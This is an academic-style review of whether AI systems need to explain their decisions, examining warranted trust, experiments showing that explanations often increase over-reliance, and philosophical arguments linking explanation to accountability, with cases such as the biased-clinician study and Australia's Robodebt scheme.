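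An inductive basis for trust relies on the assumption that new cases resemble old ones in whatever respects affect the system. Someone who doesn't know what the system responds to can't be sure which respects those are. Baron also uses the example of a ladder, but people know roughly what makes ladders fail, such as rotten wood or soft ground. The owner of the alien device doesn't know what would make it fail. If he develops a nut allergy, he can't tell from his hundred good dinners whether the device will take it into account.

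Medicines are also easier to trust without an explanation than many AI systems. Each tablet contains the same compound as those in the trial, whereas a company may retrain its model every few months. Doctors know broadly what can change a drug's effect, such as kidney disease or another medicine, but a neural network may respond to features of an image that no doctor would think to test.

Baron's defenders can reply that hospitals should test systems under many conditions and keep checking results after they start using them. This is a good answer when the correct result is soon known, as when a biopsy settles whether a patient has cancer. It works less well for the bank, which eventually learns whether the applicants it approves repay, but never learns whether those it refuses would have. Its records therefore can't show whether its refusals were right. The bank could find out by lending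 to a random sample of the people its model would refuse, but that would cost it money.

The applicant needs an explanation more than the owner of the alien device does, because she has no results of her own to go by. Cheon (2025) argues that explicability supports the warranted trust of people who receive decisions, as well as the autonomy of those who make them. An explanation may reveal an obvious mistake, such as a missed payment that wasn't hers, but it can't replace the results she lacks.

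An output's accuracy also doesn't settle whether anyone should act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, object that Durán and Jongsma move too quickly from reasons to believe an output to reasons to act on it. Durán and Pozzi illustrate the difference with a neural network that, two researchers reported in 2016, could tell convicted criminals from other people by photographs of their faces. A judge who sent someone to prison on that basis would act unjustly, however accurate the network was. So explanation may still be needed even if trust doesn't require it. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, reviews four papers that reject the need for explanation and concludes that responsible AI may still require it.

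### A model that responds to the scanner label

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Patients who are too ill to leave their beds have their X-rays taken with a portable scanner, which prints a small label in the corner of the image. Everyone else goes to a fixed scanner that prints a different label. Of the last 1,000 patients, the results were as follows:

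| Scanner | Patients with pneumonia | Patients without pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Portable | 475 | 25 |
| Fixed | 25 | 475 |

The network diagnosed pneumonia in everyone with the portable label and in nobody with the fixed one. It was right for 95% of the 1,000 patients, although it had learned nothing about lungs. Testing it on more X-rays from the same hospital would have given about the same accuracy. Then a doctor looked at a saliency map and saw that it highlighted only the label's pixels.

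The record was accurate, and about 95% of the diagnoses will be correct as long as the hospital keeps sending patients to the two scanners in the same way. But the diagnoses add nothing to what the doctor could learn by asking which scanner took the picture. And if the hospital buys enough portable scanners for everyone, the network will diagnose pneumonia in every patient. If half of the patients have pneumonia, as before, its accuracy will fall to 50%.

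Real networks have made similar errors. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals than on new X-rays from the hospitals where their training data came from.

This case supports the demand for explanation but does not prove that explanation is necessary. The hospital could have found the fault by covering the labels and running the network again, which is a form of robustness analysis. It could also have noticed that the network gave the same answer to everyone on the same scanner. But someone would first have had to suspect the scanner. The saliency map showed the doctor where to look, which is a large practical advantage when an image contains thousands of features that might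 matter. Since saliency maps can be unfaithful, covering the labels would still be a sensible next step.

A reassuring saliency map deserves less weight than an alarming one. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported that a network for detecting collapsed lungs did worse on patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. A drain lies inside the chest, so a map that highlighted it could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network was examining the lung. Because explanations of this kind are better at exposing bad reasons than at establishing good ones, they help people more with well-placed distrust than with trust.

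### Trusting as monitoring less

Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), reach a similar conclusion from a definition of trust. They define trust as relying on something while monitoring it little or not at all. In the fullest form of trust, a person also believes that the thing is trustworthy and monitors it less because of that belief. An explanation contributes to well-founded trust only if it justifies the belief and, through the belief, justifies monitoring less.

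They compare four doctors who use the same diagnostic system. One has studied its errors for years and now seldom checks it, with good reason. Another believes it is useful but checks it because she knows it makes mistakes that a skilled doctor can catch. A third seldom checks it because his colleagues like it and the screen is easy to use, so he trusts it as much as the first doctor does, but without good reasons. A fourth started work last week and checks everything.

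Some philosophers doubt that monitoring less is enough to turn reliance into trust. Durán and Pozzi ask why reliance should involve constant checking, since people rely on many things they never check. The definition is still useful, because researchers can count how often a doctor checks a system, whereas good will is much harder to measure.

It also leads Ferrario and Loi to argue that explanations do not justify a doctor in trusting a system more. Its reliability depends on how well its outputs match the facts, which an explanation does not change. Engineers may use explanations to find and fix faults, but they must then test whether the repaired system is better. A doctor who reads an explanation of a particular diagnosis is monitoring the system, which by their definition is the opposite of trusting it. *Attitudinal Tensions in the Joint Pursuit of Explainable and Trusted AI* describes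 the same conflict, in which a doctor has to question a system to make good use of its explanations but has to put such questions aside to trust it.

The patient is in a different position, because she has to trust the doctor and the system together. Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about whether an image shows skin cancer. He hesitates to overrule it because it is, on average, more accurate than doctors with his experience. An explanation then shows him that the system's output was based on pixels far from the lesion, so he follows his own judgement. If explanations help doctors recognise errors in this way, the doctor and the system together become more reliable. Patients then have a better reason to trust the pair, and the public can trust AI in medicine partly because doctors do not trust it completely.

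This is the most convincing role for explanation in warranted trust, but it depends on how doctors use the explanations. The dermatologist might have overruled a correct diagnosis because the highlighted pixels looked odd, or accepted a wrong one because they fell on the lesion. Ferrario and Loi offer their account as a philosophical argument and call for experiments to measure whether doctors and systems make better decisions together when the doctors receive explanations.

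## What explanations do to trust and reliance in experiments

Ferrario and Loi describe a dermatologist who rejects a bad diagnosis because an explanation shows that the system based it on the wrong part of the image. Psychologists and computer scientists have often tested whether people use explanations this way, and have found that people mostly don't. People who receive an explanation tend to trust the system slightly more and, in many experiments, follow its advice more often, including when it is wrong. Explanations helped most clearly in tasks where they made the advice quick to check.

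### Trust, reliance and telling good advice from bad

Experimenters can ask people how much they trust a system, usually by having them rate statements on a scale. They can also count how often people follow its advice, or compare how often they follow correct and incorrect advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that made this comparison, and argue that neither simpler measure can replace it. People may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or have to use one they distrust. Counting how often people follow advice can also mislead, because someone who would have given the same answer alone has not relied on the system.

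For this reason, 20 of the 22 studies had people decide alone first, then showed them the advice and let them change their answer. The informative cases are disagreements in which either the person or the system is right. Researchers count how often people keep their answer when they were right and how often they switch when the system was right. Someone who always follows the system gets a perfect score on switching and zero on keeping, so only a person who can tell good advice from bad does well on both.

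### How explanations affect reported trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies published between 2017 and 2024. They found an average correlation of 0.196 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.174 to 0.218. (A later passage in the paper gives 0.194, which makes no practical difference.)

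They call this correlation moderate in their abstract and weak in their results section. "Weak" is more accurate, because squaring 0.196 gives 0.038, which means differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust. If both quantities follow a bell curve, about 56 of every 100 people whose system is more explainable than average will trust it more than average, compared with 50 if there were no correlation.

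The narrow confidence interval applies to the average correlation, not to any particular system. About 78% of the variation between the studies' results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. The spread Atf and Lewis report implies that the true correlation ranges from about zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting. Two thirds of the studies measured trust with questionnaires, and the analysis concentrates on systems that classify or predict rather than generate text. The direction of the effect is also uncertain. When the same people rate a system's explanations and their trust in it, those who already like the system may rate both highly.

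People may also report one thing and do another. In an online experiment reported in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026), 218 people rated six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. They saw each applicant's CV and an algorithm's estimate of how well the applicant fitted the job. Three of the six estimates were 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five facts, such as the applicant's final grade and English skills, had affected the estimate. The charts for the wrong estimates were also wrong. One applicant had an above-average grade and spoke fluent English, but the chart showed both as lowering his estimate. The researchers expected participants to compare the chart with the CV and notice the mistake.

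Participants who saw the charts stayed closer to the wrong estimates than those who didn't. When the estimates were right, the charts made little difference. Reported trust was about the same with and without charts, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the effect. But participants with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm higher, at an average of 3.0 out of 5, compared with 2.6 without charts.

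People resisted the errors to some extent. Their ratings differed by an average of 27 points from the wrong estimates and 15 points from the right ones. The "right" estimates came from only six graduate students, so some disagreement with them may have been reasonable.

### When more reliance means worse decisions

Whether extra reliance does harm depends on how often the system is right. Suppose people answer yes-or-no questions with a model's advice. Without explanations, they follow right advice 70% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time. Explanations raise these figures to 85% and 70%. Since there are only two answers, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the question right. With a model that is right 80 times in 100, people without explanations therefore get

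80 × 0.70 + 20 × 0.60 = 56 + 12 = 68

questions right out of 100. The same calculation gives the other results:

| | Accuracy with a model right 80 times in 100 | Accuracy with a model right 50 times in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 65% |
| With explanations | 74% | 57.5% |

Explanations have the same effect on people's behaviour in both columns. They make people worse at telling good advice from bad, since the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15. The better model's results hide this because much more of its advice is right. Explanations raise people's accuracy by 15 points on questions where the model is right and lower it by 30 points where the model is wrong, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right more than two thirds of the time. Even with the better model,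 people who see explanations reach 74% accuracy, when they could have reached 80% by accepting all of its advice.

An experiment that uses only a good model can therefore make explanations look more useful than they are. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) is an extreme case. Explanations improved participants' accuracy, but participants saw only correct advice, as the researchers acknowledge, so over-reliance could not have lowered anyone's score.

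### Do explanations improve decisions?

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles in which people classified cases and researchers scored their answers as right or wrong. In comparisons involving 4,589 participants, people with explained AI advice did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95% interval 0.28 to 0.76). If one person were picked at random from each group, the one with explained advice would do better about 64% of the time.

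But those people had received the model's predictions as well as the explanations. To find out what the explanations added, Haag compared explained advice with AI advice alone, using data from 7,706 participants. The difference was only 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. At that size, a person with explanations would do better than one with AI advice alone about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

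Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag graded each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the exclusion of participants after the experiment began. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which was not statistically significant, 0.11 in studies that raised some concerns, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant, so explanations may add nothing on average.

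When Haag removed five outlying results out of 68, most of the variation between studies disappeared and the average effect stayed at 0.10. This suggests that the effect is usually small, rather than that large benefits in some settings cancel out large harms in others. The kind of explanation, whether a feature attribution, a counterfactual or a set of similar examples, made no significant difference. Haag left out experiments in which people saw explanations only after finishing a task, so explanations may still help people learn.

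Specialists show the same pattern. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with an AI prediction. Adding a saliency map raised accuracy to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

### Clinicians shown a biased model

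*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest test of the dermatologist's case, an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw some AI predictions from ordinary models and some from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw images showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

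Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The AI predictions changed their accuracy as follows:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations thus recovered only about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, and according to Healthcare Dive this improvement was not statistically significant. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says that the images highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who noticed this had as good a reason to reject the diagnosis as the imagined dermatologist, but most of the harm remained. The study used written cases, whereas clinicians on a hospital ward can examine the patient and ask a colleague. Still, the result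 counts strongly against assuming that professionals will catch a model's errors when they can see which features it used.

### Explanations in conversation

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better when they can talk to the system instead of reading a fixed chart. In the experiment, 306 people each judged ten loan applicants with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice and decided again. One group received no explanations. A second could consult a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including attributions and counterfactuals. Two groups received the same information through a scripted chat, and for one of them the chat also highlighted the reasons participants had given for their first decision. In the last group, the language model GPT-4 answered questions using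 the same five explanation methods.

| Explanation | Final answer agreed with the AI | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Switched from a wrong answer to right advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 89% | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Scripted chat using own reasons | 85% | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| Language model | 89% | 11% | 48% | 63% |

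Every form of explanation made people agree with the AI more and keep their own right answers less often. The language model had the largest effect. People who talked to it kept a right answer against wrong advice only 11% of the time, significantly less often than those who used the dashboard. Only the plain scripted chat made people significantly more likely to switch to right advice. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups because the gains and losses largely cancelled out, and every group was less accurate than the AI alone.

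Little of this showed in the questionnaires. Scores rose with explanations on only one of the three trust scales, which measured whether people found the system understandable and predictable, and the rise was not significant for those who talked to the language model. That group was also the worst at identifying which facts about an applicant most influenced the AI's output.

He and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people overestimate how well they understand something after hearing it explained. Their data fit this explanation but do not establish it. The language-model group spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, against 22 for the group without explanations, and tired participants may simply have stopped arguing. GPT-4 is also an old model, so the experiment is better evidence that fluent conversation can increase over-reliance than of how much current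 systems increase it.

### When explanations help

People can't use an explanation to catch an AI's mistake if they don't read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) gave people advice from an AI and asked them to predict which university students would drop out. To test attention, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants who saw it, 87% did not follow it. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice and explanation before making their final choice.

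Participants may have missed the hidden instruction for reasons other than laziness. It appeared in the easiest case, where everyone had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed, so they had little reason to read further. Spillner and colleagues concede that they hid it too well. Participants spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the advice, but these figures include people who received no explanations, so they do not show that the explanations helped.

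*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against what they would gain by checking. Many earlier experiments used explanations that were as hard to check as the original task was to do. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gains little from a list of the AI's estimates for each ingredient, because checking the list takes as much guesswork. On this view, explanations should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

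In five experiments, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted route made no difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted wrong suggestions less often than people who saw only the suggested exit. In further experiments, over-reliance fell more when the explanation was easier to check, and it also fell when participants earned more for correct answers.

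Mazes suit explanations unusually well because an unbroken route to an exit both explains the answer and proves it correct. The bar charts in the hiring experiment and the highlighted X-rays in the clinician study showed only what had influenced the model. To use them, people also had to know what should have influenced it and then work out the right answer themselves.

Another way to reduce over-reliance is to make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them wait for it. Raees and Papangelis list this "cognitive forcing" and second opinions among the methods that improved people's ability to follow right advice and reject wrong advice. They list attributions and similar examples among those that had no effect. But Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study in which forcing made people reject more right advice as well as more wrong advice. Its participants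 also performed best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so asking them which design they trusted would have been a poor way to choose one.

Explanations are therefore most likely to help when they make an answer easier to check than to find, and when people have a reason to check it. A system that answers a question about a long contract can quote the clause it relied on, and a reader can find that clause in a minute. The bank's clerk can look up a missed payment that an explanation mentions, but he has no quick way to check how many points it should take off the score.

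## Why accountability is thought to need explanations

An explanation that does little to improve a decision may still help people hold someone responsible for it afterwards. Floridi and colleagues assumed this when they grouped intelligibility and accountability under the term "explicability". But whether accountability requires an explanation of the bank's model depends on what accountability is and whose conduct is being judged.

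### An actor, a forum and consequences

The most useful definition of accountability comes from the study of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body the actor must answer to. The actor has to tell the forum what it did, and explain and justify it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

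Suppose the woman the bank refused complains to a financial ombudsman. The bank has to give its reasons. The ombudsman asks why years at an address should count, finds the answer weak, and tells the bank to reconsider. If the bank could ignore the ombudsman's letters, or if it faced no possible consequences whatever it wrote, it would only be supplying information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. Many ombudsmen cannot enforce their findings and rely on parliament to put pressure on the people responsible. Bad publicity also counts as a consequence.

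Bovens lists at least five kinds of forum: parliaments and other political bodies, courts, auditors and other administrative bodies, professional peers, and social groups such as clients and charities. These forums apply different standards and want different information. A bank might convince its auditors that its model predicts defaults well but fail to convince a court that the model is fair to women.

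Accountability in this sense differs from three things that people often confuse with it:

- Transparency. A bank that publishes its formula is transparent, but nobody in particular has to examine the formula, and the bank doesn't have to answer questions about it.
- Liability. This is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under strict liability, a company must pay even if it was not at fault, so a court may never need to ask why it acted.
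- Blame. A forum can call a bank to account and conclude that it did nothing wrong.

People also use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a positive quality in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, in which a forum can hold an actor to account. A bank may intend to be open and fair even if no forum can question it.

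### The argument from accountability to explanation

The case for explaining models can be set out as follows:

1. A forum can judge an actor's conduct only if it knows why the actor acted.
2. When a model shapes a decision, part of the reason for the decision lies in the model.
3. Therefore, a forum can judge such a decision only if it has an explanation of the model.

The first premise is true of only some standards. A regulator that forbids large gaps between the approval rates of equally qualified men and women can find a gap by counting. But many standards concern the reasons for a decision. A bank is allowed to refuse someone a loan because she has missed payments, but not because she is a woman, and the refusal letter could look the same in both cases. A forum that applies such a standard has to find out the actual reason for the decision.

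The second premise is true of an individual refusal. If the clerk always follows the score, the only reason he can give is that the score was 3. The premise is less true of the bank's conduct as a whole. People at the bank chose what the model should predict, which records to train it on and where to set the limit, and their reasons are in memos and meeting notes. If the bank never tested its model, it behaved badly regardless of what the model computes.

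Even if both premises hold, only the forum needs the explanation, and it may get one the customer never sees. Kim and Routledge (2021), in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, describe a couple who applied in 2019 for the Apple Card, which Apple developed with Goldman Sachs. The husband received a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and her credit score was higher. Customer service staff blamed the algorithm. New York's financial regulator then examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants, along with the bank's reasons for the decisions people had complained about. It reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

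Four groups of philosophers have given fuller arguments for explanation. They disagree about who should receive it and what it should contain.

### Looking after one's own interests

Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) begins with a complex, proprietary model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poor schoolteachers. The city used the model's output in deciding whom to dismiss, and teachers who were fired couldn't find anyone to explain why. Vredenburgh argues that people in this position lose the ability to practice what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning their conduct to meet them, and getting mistakes or unfair treatment corrected. This ability is especially important in institutions that people can't realistically avoid and where others have authority over them, such as schools, courts and the credit system.

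Vredenburgh argues that people who want to challenge a decision need to know the rule behind it and the reasons for that rule, and that evidence of wrongdoing is not enough, even though it can be easier to get. Several employers rejected Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, for low-skilled jobs after he took personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family. If they were told only that they had been rejected because of a credit score, they would not know that the employer was using it as a stand-in for trustworthiness, or that it is a doubtful one.

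Vredenburgh makes the right easier to satisfy by requiring only a high-level description of the rules. The bank would tell the applicant that it deducts points for missed payments, and why it thinks this is appropriate. It would also tell her what generally helps people repay loans, so that she could improve her prospects rather than merely learn how to get a better score from the model. For a neural network, Vredenburgh would accept a post-hoc description based on a simpler model. The proposal is weakest here, because the description may be unfaithful to the network in the very case someone wants to dispute.

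### Consent that needs topping up

Kim and Routledge derive a right to explanation from informed consent. People who accept a company's terms agree to let it use their data based on an explanation given in advance. But a company that uses machine learning can't say in advance everything it will do with the data or infer from them. Kim and Routledge conclude that consent is incomplete unless the company also gives people some assurance that they can trust it, and that a readiness to explain itself later is uniquely suited to providing that assurance.

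They distinguish two explanations a company would owe after the event. Someone harmed or wronged by a decision could demand a remedial explanation, which identifies who should put things right and forms part of a genuine apology. Anyone whose data the company uses could ask for an updating explanation, even without suspecting harm, because a person who trusted the company last year needs new information to decide whether to keep trusting it. For example, a jobseeker could ask how a recruitment site had used her data to choose which vacancies to show her.

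The argument covers only cases where consent matters. Kim and Routledge accept that a right to explanation loses much of its basis where consent is unnecessary, as when a tax office acts without asking for it. Many companies ask for consent from people who have little choice about giving it. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that consent carries moral weight only if there is a reasonable alternative to giving it.

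### Power that citizens can check

Lazar's own argument is about power, the one-way ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He holds that people with power must use it to produce good results, follow proper procedures, and have the right to use it, usually because the community has authorised them. He adds a "publicity requirement", under which citizens must be able to find out whether the use of power meets these standards.

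Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them secretly and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some litter, the constable can't prove that the town appointed him. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority at all. Similarly, an agency that uses a secret or inscrutable system can't show citizens that it is acting within its powers.

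Lazar argues that the agency owes explanations mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person it decided about. It does not have to explain every decision unprompted, but it must be able to explain its system to a reasonably competent citizen. The explanation should cover what rules the system applies, what data engineers trained it on, whether it treats like cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the input would reverse the result. It should also include a record of which people did what, and who authorised them. If publishing the details would help people cheat, the community's representatives can receive them in private.

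Lazar answers Alex London's point that patients reasonably prefer an unexplained treatment that works. In medicine, trials can measure success, patients usually have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. These conditions are often missing when a government or company uses AI to exercise power. Lazar's argument is strongest for public agencies, and for platforms that do a government's work by enforcing copyright. An ordinary company has only the community's permission to operate, and he concedes that his procedural standards may not apply to it. The bank would then owe the public less than a benefits agency does.

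### A decision-maker who can answer

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) discuss moral responsibility, in the sense of deserving praise or blame. They imagine a company whose software ranks job applicants and places April, a Black woman, last because of her race and sex. If the software rejects her automatically, there may be nobody to blame. The developers may have tested it carefully and still been unable to foresee this result, and the company may have had good reason to rely on their tests. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Baum and colleagues want to close it, partly so that someone has a reason to be careful and partly so that April can demand an apology from a person who wronged her.

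Their solution is to have a human resources manager, Herbert, make the final decision. But people are directly responsible only for what they were in a position to know they were doing. For example, someone who turns on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is not to blame for the death. If Herbert follows the software without seeing its reasons, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. If he learned that the software relied on her college, hobbies and postcode, he might recognise the college as historically Black and check how the software ranked similar candidates.

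Reasons matter most when Herbert and the software disagree. Suppose he puts April in his top three and the software leaves her out. The software may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her qualifications soon quit for better jobs. Without its reasons he can't tell which, so keeping her or dropping her would be equally arbitrary. He could consult the software's past record, but success in hiring is hard to measure, and his own record may be just as good. He also can't dismiss disagreements as rare exceptions, because the software can improve his decisions only if it sometimes changes his mind.

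This solution is weak because people can be in a position to know something without noticing it. Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians explanations that revealed a biased model's reliance on irrelevant features, but most of the harm to the clinicians' accuracy remained. If Herbert makes the same mistake, the explanation will have made him easier to blame, which his employer may even welcome, without making him much better at protecting April.

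It can be hard to find out who in an organisation contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. A forum can also deal with this by holding the whole organisation, or its head, to account without settling each employee's share of the blame. Baum and colleagues limit their argument to moral responsibility and accept that the law might make companies pay regardless. April may still want an apology from the person who rejected her, but a court can order the company to compensate her without identifying that person.

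### Judging results instead of reasons

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Elanor Taylor (2023) doubts that automated systems can provide the explanations people want. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that her short loan history counted against her. She may reasonably ask why loan history matters. A long history could be a sign of careful borrowing, or it could matter only because richer people tend to have longer ones, which would make the rule less fair. She is asking for the kind of reason people have for what they do, and Taylor thinks it may make no sense to ask software for one. Companies have such reasons but often keep them secret.

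Taylor therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If automated decisions consistently favour the rich or worsen racial injustice, that is enough to justify acting against them, however the software works. This approach would help a regulator with access to thousands of decisions more than it would help the mortgage applicant, who can't learn from aggregate figures whether the bank has confused her records with someone else's. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

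The American legal scholar Aziz Huq also shifts attention to how well systems perform. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he rejects a general right to have a person decide and proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% risk of default do default. Calibration alone would be too weak a protection, because if 10% of all applicants default, a model that gives everyone a 10% risk is perfectly calibrated but can't tell them apart. Huq's right also covers due process, privacy and discrimination. But a court that enforced it would still be a forum in Bovens's sense, and would need the company to explain how it had built and tested the model.

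Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that there is no right to an explanation for most decisions and most kinds of explanation. According to MINT Research's summary, they accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes, but think a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

### Explaining decisions, and explaining design

Scott Robbins argued in 2019 that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A refused loan calls for an explanation whether a clerk or a computer refused it, while a trivial decision needs none. He also argued that people can check a decision by its explanation only if they know which considerations are acceptable. In that case, he argued, they could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need opaque machine learning. This second argument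 is overstated, since people can recognise an unacceptable reason, such as race, without being able to list every good reason and its proper weight.

If only the decision needs explaining, an organisation can sometimes use an opaque model and still explain what it decides. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) describes a health insurer whose software pays claims that score highly enough and sends the rest to an employee, who judges them without AI assistance. An employee who rejects a claim can therefore explain why to the person who made it. Another system suggests tests for patients who may have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and doctors base the diagnosis on the results. A bank could copy the insurer by letting software approve applications but not refuse them.

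This arrangement leaves one decision unexplained, namely whom to examine. If the insurer's software sends claims from one neighbourhood to an employee far more often, people there will wait longer and face more questions, even if the employee treats every claim fairly. Someone would still have to check how the software sorts the claims.

Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), explain why a description of the model may not be enough for such a check. They separate rules that people can't understand from rules they understand but can't see a reason for. Suppose a lender's model deducts points from anyone who fills in the form entirely in capital letters. An applicant can understand this rule without knowing whether it is reasonable. To find out, a forum needs to know how the lender chose its data, what it was trying to predict, what alternatives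 it considered and how it tested the result. Selbst and Barocas therefore recommend that companies document these choices while they develop a model. The records would also provide much of the information Lazar wants about who did what.

### Whether AI faces a double standard

Taylor also warns that explaining automated decisions fully would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone scrutinised actuaries or bank managers. John Zerilli and colleagues had already asked in 2019 whether critics were holding AI to a double standard. People justify their decisions by giving reasons, not by describing what happened in their brains, and the reasons are sometimes rationalisations. They argued that if a court accepts such reasons from a loan officer, it should not demand a detailed account of a model's inner workings.

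Lazar replies that human officials can explain a good deal without revealing their private motives. They can say what procedure they followed, what evidence they used, whether they treated similar cases alike and who authorised them. This reply supports the demand for explanation but not a higher standard for AI, because organisations could answer the same questions about their software.

In 2022, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued for holding algorithms to a higher standard than people in some situations. One good reason is that people know how loan officers think, so when an officer says she refused someone over missed payments, they can guess fairly well what else would have influenced her. They would not guess that a network for detecting pneumonia was responding to the scanner's label. A faulty model may also decide every application a bank receives, while a prejudiced clerk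 affects only the clerk's own customers. And a model's decisions can be easier to explain, since engineers can rerun the model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a clerk. These differences justify more testing and better records for models, but they don't require a bank to account for all 12,100 weights in its network.

### Robodebt

Most of this debate concerns models that nobody can read, but accountability can fail when the software is simple. The Australian government's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to late 2019, relied on one line of arithmetic:

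assumed fortnightly income = annual income ÷ 26

To find overpaid benefits, the scheme compared recipients' annual income in tax records with the income they had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight. If the figures differed and the person did not supply further evidence, the software spread the annual income evenly across the year and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earned 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and received 500 dollars a fortnight in benefits for the other half. The software would average her 26,000 dollars in wages over the whole year, giving 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100, that income would have entitled her to only 50 dollars a fortnight. The software would calculate that she had been overpaid by 450 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and bill her for 5,850 dollars,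 although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing.

Vredenburgh and Lazar both use Robodebt to support their arguments. Vredenburgh points out that knowing the general method is enough to see why it produces false debts, without details of how an official or a computer handled a particular case. This is correct, and knowing the method helped critics attack the scheme. But journalists, lawyers and campaigners had publicly explained the fault by early 2017, and the government kept using averaging for more than two years after that.

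Several forums were available during that time. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in a series of cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the rulings helped few people beyond those who had brought the cases. A Senate committee recommended in June 2017 that the government suspend the scheme, but it could not force the government to do so. The national ombudsman also investigated, but a royal commission later found that officials had misled the ombudsman.

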